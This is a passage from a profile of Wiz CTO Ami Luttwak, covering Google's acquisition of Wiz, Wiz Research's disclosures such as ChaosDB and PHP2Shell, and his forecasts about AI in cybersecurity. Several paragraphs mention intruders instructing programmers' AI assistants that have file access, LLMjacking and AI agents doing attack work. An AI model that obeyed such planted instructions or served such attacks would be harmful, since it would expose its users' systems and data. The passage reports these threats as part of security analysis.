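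The deal took almost a year to close. In February 2026 the European Commission approved it without conditions after concluding that it would not substantially reduce competition in cybersecurity or cloud computing. That removed the last major regulatory obstacle, and Google completed the purchase on 11 March.

At the Globes conference that June, an interviewer reminded Luttwak that he had once named Gemini, Google's family of AI models, as one of the reasons for agreeing to sell. Luttwak replied that taking Wiz to the next level had meant joining Google and getting "access to the most amazing AI minds in the world". He presented this as only part of the decision. Google Cloud has since said that one aim of the partnership is to use Gemini and the work of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, to help code and infrastructure repair themselves.

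This explains why Google appealed to Luttwak, but not why Wiz sold when it did. He dated the talks to two years earlier, which would be the summer of 2024, when Google already had its AI researchers and Wiz still said no. The higher price, the termination fee and the change of administration better explain why Wiz accepted in 2025. Luttwak was also speaking as a Google employee, three months after the sale closed.

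### Whether Wiz can stay neutral

The founders had left Microsoft to build the "Switzerland" of cloud security, and now they work for Google, another big cloud provider. A company that uses Wiz on Amazon's cloud has given a Google subsidiary permission to read its settings and copy its disks. It may also worry that Wiz will support new Google services first, or that Google's sales staff will use Wiz to win customers away from Amazon.

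Google's Pichai and Kurian presented the purchase as a way to secure companies that use several cloud providers, according to CTech's *We don’t make deals like this every day*. Wiz's home page, *AI Cybersecurity for All Your Cloud and AI Applications*, still advertises protection "across every cloud".

Google also has a financial reason to keep its word. Many of Wiz's customers rely on Amazon or Microsoft, and they would have little use for a product that worked properly only on Google's cloud. Wiz also depends on Amazon for the database that runs its graph and for sales through Amazon's online marketplace, which had passed $100 million by June 2023. Favouring Google would put a good part of the $32 billion at risk. Google doesn't have to adapt Wiz to its rivals' clouds either, since the product already worked on all the main ones before the sale.

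Competitors still see an opening. *עשה אקזיט בגיל 16 ומרוויח עשרות מיליונים מהוואקום של וויז* (גלעד, 2026), a Hebrew interview for Globes, presents the cloud security company Upwind as a beneficiary of the sale. In the interview, Upwind's head, Amiram Shachar, talks about interest from Amazon and Microsoft, which he has an obvious reason to play up. But one of his investors is Gili Raanan, who backed both Adallom and Wiz.

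There is no sign so far that large customers are leaving. By its own count, Wiz served 45% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, in 2024 and more than 65% in November 2026. But large companies change security suppliers slowly, so any departures might not show yet. Eight months after the sale closed, it is too early to tell whether Wiz will keep supporting new Amazon and Microsoft services as quickly as Google's.

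## His work as CTO of Wiz and his public views on AI

In November 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance still listed Luttwak as CTO of Wiz and head of Wiz Research. Wiz describes the job more vaguely, saying he "leads the strategic vision".

Several people below him have jobs that overlap with his. Alon Schindel is vice president of AI and threat research, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Security in the Age of Instant Exploits* (2026). Gal Nagli heads offensive security, which means attacking customers' systems with their permission to find weak points before attackers do. Solal Raveh's title is "CTO Product Infrastructure". Luttwak therefore probably sets the direction for several technical leaders and leaves them to run most teams day to day.

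### How he runs engineering

In April 2026 Luttwak wrote an article for Calcalist, *What it takes to build a company like Wiz*, with six lessons on hiring, speed, branding and expanding abroad. He had earlier told Index Ventures that at Wiz "engineers don't always do what product tells them to do". In many software companies, product managers decide what customers need and engineers build it, but Luttwak's engineers can refuse a feature if they see no way to make it work for every customer.

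He also told Index Ventures that a company should start from the customer's "pain" and ask what would help right now. The two rules can conflict, since a large customer may badly want something that only it will use. He says that in those cases the engineers get their way. This fits his experience at Microsoft, where he cut most of Adallom's features.

Raveh described the CTO's office in alphalist.CTO Podcast's *$32B Lessons* (2025). Wiz split its technical leadership into three or four tracks, each covering a field of expertise, and had tried and failed to copy teams from one location to another. According to a summary of the episode on Poddtoppen, a podcast directory, the office moved from building ordinary teams to trying out new ideas quickly, much like the incubation projects Luttwak oversaw at Microsoft. All of this comes from Wiz's staff and investors, so it describes how the company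 means to work, and a former engineer might describe it differently.

### ChaosDB and the work of Wiz Research

Wiz Research reports the flaws it finds to the supplier before publishing them. The work makes customers safer and is very good advertising. The ChaosDB case made the team widely known in August 2021.

Nir Ohfeld and Sagi Tzadik, two of the team's researchers, found the flaw in Cosmos DB, a database service on Microsoft's Azure cloud that thousands of companies used. It was in an add-on for analysing and charting data, which Microsoft had switched on by default earlier that year. The flaw let the researchers get other customers' primary keys. Anyone with a customer's primary key can read, change or delete everything in that customer's database until the customer replaces the key.

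Wiz reported the flaw to Microsoft on 12 August, three days after finding it, and Microsoft turned the add-on off within 48 hours. Any keys an attacker had already copied would still work, however. Microsoft couldn't replace the keys itself, so two weeks after the report it emailed more than 30% of Cosmos DB's customers asking them to create new ones. It paid Wiz $40,000 and said it had no sign that anyone besides the researchers had obtained keys.

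Luttwak, who had been CTO of Microsoft's Cloud Security Group less than two years earlier, told Reuters that the Cosmos DB flaw was "the worst cloud vulnerability you can imagine". He also warned that customers who had received no email could be at risk. Luttwak had a commercial interest in stressing the danger, but the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, also urged Cosmos DB customers to replace their keys. A company could have chosen every setting correctly and still had its data exposed, because the mistake was in Microsoft's part of the system.

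Ohfeld and Tzadik found ChaosDB, while Luttwak led the team and spoke for it. He was more directly involved in an earlier project, which Wiz lists among his posts and which he presented with his colleague Shir Tamari at the 2021 Black Hat conference. In November 2020, when Wiz was less than a year old, the team mapped every service on Amazon's cloud that allows access from other accounts. A service that collects logs, for example, must be able to write files to a customer's storage and reliably identify whose storage to use. The team found flaws in three services that let anyone read from or write to other Amazon customers' accounts.

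The team's best-known early findings therefore concern Google's two main cloud rivals. The Cloud Security Alliance's list of Wiz discoveries also includes a flaw in a Google service, but the team published it years before Google bought Wiz. Customers can reasonably ask whether the team will be as quick to publish flaws in Google's services now that Google owns it.

The team also examines AI companies. In January 2025 Nagli found that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI laboratory, had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations with the chatbot and secret keys. Luttwak told Reuters that DeepSeek closed the database within an hour of Wiz's warning, but that others had probably found it first because it was so easy to find. Companies outside AI had been making the same mistake for years, and DeepSeek had grown very fast.

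### What he forecast in 2025

In July 2025, while the sale to Google was pending, Luttwak told Konrad that AI might make Wiz's interface largely irrelevant in a year or two. He said the company had invested heavily in displaying its security graph nicely, and "maybe it's not important anymore". He was still deciding what might replace it. The possibilities included an agent (an AI program that carries out tasks by itself) that worked beside an engineer in the code editor, and one that worked unattended.

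Sixteen months later Wiz still has the interface and features the graph prominently on its home page, though it now presents the graph mainly as the context that automated tools need to fix risks and respond to attacks. People can also use more of Wiz without opening the interface. In May 2026 the company began showing its findings inside Lovable, a service that builds applications from a customer's description, according to Vulners, a database of security notices. Six months later it launched an agent that looks for hidden AI risks in companies, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *Wiz AI Security Agent Launches to Find Hidden Enterprise AI Risks* (2026).

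The forecast, which runs until July 2027, looks about half right. Luttwak was talking about the picture on the screen, which matters less if a programmer sees the warning in Lovable or an agent reads it first. The data behind the picture has probably become more valuable, because an agent needs information about how a company's servers and permissions connect as much as a person does.

His other theme that year was vibe coding, which means describing software to an AI model that then writes the code. He told Business Insider, as quoted in The American Bazaar, that a company may have hundreds of developers for every security person, and that a developer can now vibe-code something in an hour. Engineers under pressure to move fast tell the security team they will deal with its concerns later.

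Luttwak took this further in September 2025 on Equity, a TechCrunch podcast. He argued that a coding agent does what its user asks, so it won't build securely unless somebody tells it to. According to *Vibe coding?*, the episode notes by Bellan, Korosec and colleagues (2025), his message was that AI tools create more vulnerable code by default and that attackers already exploit this at scale. Attackers had also begun to use prompts, the plain-language instructions given to AI models. Many programmers now have an AI assistant on their computers with access to their files, and an intruder who can give it instructions may not need to write much malicious code.

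He added that even a five-person AI start-up needs a chief information security officer from its first day if it wants large customers. Wiz sells to these officers, so it gains when more companies appoint them.

*The VibeSec Reckoning*, an essay on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, supports Luttwak's concern about coding agents but argues that telling them to write secure code isn't enough. It recommends adding controls that guide the agent before it writes anything and others that check the code afterwards, including ordinary test programs that give the same answer every time. This is a useful correction to Luttwak's framing, because a user who asks for secure code may get better code but still has to find out whether it is secure.

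The best evidence of attacks on AI companies is from October 2026. In the Wiz report *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine platforms that disclosed incidents that month, and they had added three more by 3 November. They connect the attacks with "LLMjacking", in which thieves use stolen access to run AI models at somebody else's expense. Nearly all the entries link to a company's own statement or a press report, so readers can check the count without trusting Wiz. Read and McCarthy also call the attacks "agentic", meaning that AI agents carried out at least part of the work, but this is Wiz's own judgement and is harder for outsiders to check.

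### Hours instead of a month

By the spring of 2026 Luttwak sounded more urgent. At the Globes conference in June, the interviewer reminded him that two months earlier he had talked about "dangerous" models and their effect on existing defences, and asked whether his prediction had come true. Luttwak said that he himself hadn't understood how quickly AI would affect cybersecurity. He said that models were now "better than the best humans in the area of vulnerabilities" and that everything the industry had done so far had to change.

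Software companies and their customers have assumed that they have about a month to fix a critical flaw, which gives them time to test the repair before they install it. Luttwak said that attackers now work out how to use a flaw within hours, so organisations must respond within hours too. He wanted them to stop relying on static defences such as firewalls and to simulate what an attacker could do. Wiz sells a tool for this called Red Agent, an AI system that attacks customers' own systems to find weak points. Schindel makes the same case about speed to Software Engineering Daily, but he works for Luttwak's company, so his support is not independent.

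Two emergencies after the interview allow a better test. The first, in July, was a flaw in WordPress that let an outsider take over a site without a password. WordPress runs a large share of the world's websites. In *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*, a notice for the SANS Institute's Internet Storm Center, Ullrich (2026) wrote that attackers started to exploit the flaw shortly after it was announced. UT Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* puts the gap at ninety minutes. CISA gave American federal agencies three days to fix the main flaw.

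SANS sells security training, but UT Austin's security staff have no product that benefits from the alarm, so their figure of ninety minutes is good support for Luttwak. They aren't wholly independent of him, since they rely on Wiz for one detail of what the attackers left behind. CISA's emergency deadline gave federal agencies days to act, which is much shorter than a month but much longer than Luttwak's figure of hours.

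### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The second emergency involved his own team. On 21 October, *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) announced several critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs about 70% of websites. An attacker could use them to take control of a server without logging in, or to read parts of its memory. Because the flaws were in PHP itself, a website was vulnerable even if its own code had no errors. Tzadik and Ohfeld, who had found ChaosDB five years earlier, wrote the paper with Tamari and Tomer Schwartz.

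Wiz's announcement credits Wiz Research, but The Hacker News names researchers at Wiz, OpenAI and a security firm called Calif. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) focuses mainly on Calif. None of these accounts names Luttwak as one of the finders.

The history of the flaws is relevant to his claim about models and the best humans. Researchers noticed the underlying bugs in 2024 and worried about them, but could not find a way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. Two years later, Calif built working attacks with the help of AI. Tredger (2026), in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, quotes the BBC's Joe Tidy as saying that the researchers had been right in 2024 but lacked the skill to prove it without AI, in this case OpenAI's models.

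This is strong evidence that AI has changed what attackers and defenders can do, and it comes partly from journalists with nothing to sell. But skilled people chose the target and worked with the models, so the case supports a slightly different claim from Luttwak's, that a team with AI succeeded where people without it had failed. In *mythos*, their posts for the technology site Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis report that people in the industry told them Anthropic's Mythos model is good at this work but "not magical". Nagli, who uses such models every day, says in Calcalist's *Wiz’s AI hacker hunter* (2026) that they still report flaws that don't exist and that the work still needs deep expertise.

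The case supports a stronger point about speed than Luttwak made. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before a patch was available. According to The Hacker News, details of the flaws leaked only on 20 October, so the first attackers had probably learned of them some other way. Mass activity began soon after the patch came out. An organisation that responded within hours would have avoided most of this, but even an immediate response on 21 October would have been too late for a server attacked on the 17th.

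The expected wave of mass hacks mostly didn't happen, as Whittaker wrote nine days later. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The outcome can't settle this, because an exaggerated threat and one that people stopped in time look much the same afterwards.

Luttwak's rule also has a drawback. He told Globes that companies use the month to test fixes. An untested fix can break the system it was meant to protect. WordPress and PHP run so much of the web that attackers gain a great deal by being first, but rushing may make little sense for an obscure flaw in a program that only a company's accountants can reach. The advice to act within hours makes more sense alongside his and Bebee's earlier argument for fixing the most critical risks first.

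### Models as critical infrastructure

The Globes interview took place a few days after a dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic. Masnick and Gellis report that the administration had put export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and that the company shut down access to both. Asked about the export controls, Luttwak talked about what AI can now do and didn't say whether he supported them. Asked what Israelis should make of them, he said that models, like the cloud, are critical infrastructure, and that countries and companies should plan for losing access to them. He thought few products strategically depended on AI so far.

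The shutdown supports him on this point, because customers lost a tool overnight through no fault of their own. His employer sells both models and cloud computing, and may benefit if governments treat them as essential. But advice to prepare for losing a supplier applies to Google as much as to Anthropic. He said Israel hadn't done enough, but had no clear answer when the interviewer asked whether it should develop its own large language model.

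When asked whether Wiz would succeed if it started today, Luttwak said he had no idea. He thought AI had made it easier to start a company but harder to stand out, because anyone can now build something to show investors. He told new founders to start selling early, but warned that his advice might change the next day.

### Whether defenders will win

Luttwak expects AI to help both attackers and defenders, cause trouble for those who react slowly, and make systems more secure in the end. He apparently goes further in private. Nagli told Calcalist in July 2026 that Luttwak "often says" the world may eventually have no vulnerabilities. Nagli may have put this more strongly than Luttwak would.

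Their colleague Herzberg supports this in the same article by arguing that an AI model does better with more information, and that a company knows far more about its own systems than an outsider does. The company's model can therefore find, diagnose and repair a flaw before an attacker's model has identified what is there. Nagli says that Red Agent finds thousands of critical weaknesses a week in this way. Some of his numbers call for caution. He says that 65% of the Fortune 100 let the system run automatically, but that is almost the same as the share of the Fortune 100 that Wiz counts as customers.

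The argument is reasonable for a company that knows what it owns and can change it quickly, but much of the internet isn't run that way. The PHP flaws go back more than a decade, while the fixes The Hacker News lists cover only the four most recent branches. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions. To get the fixes, their owners would have to move to a newer version, which can break an old website, and some have probably forgotten the server exists.
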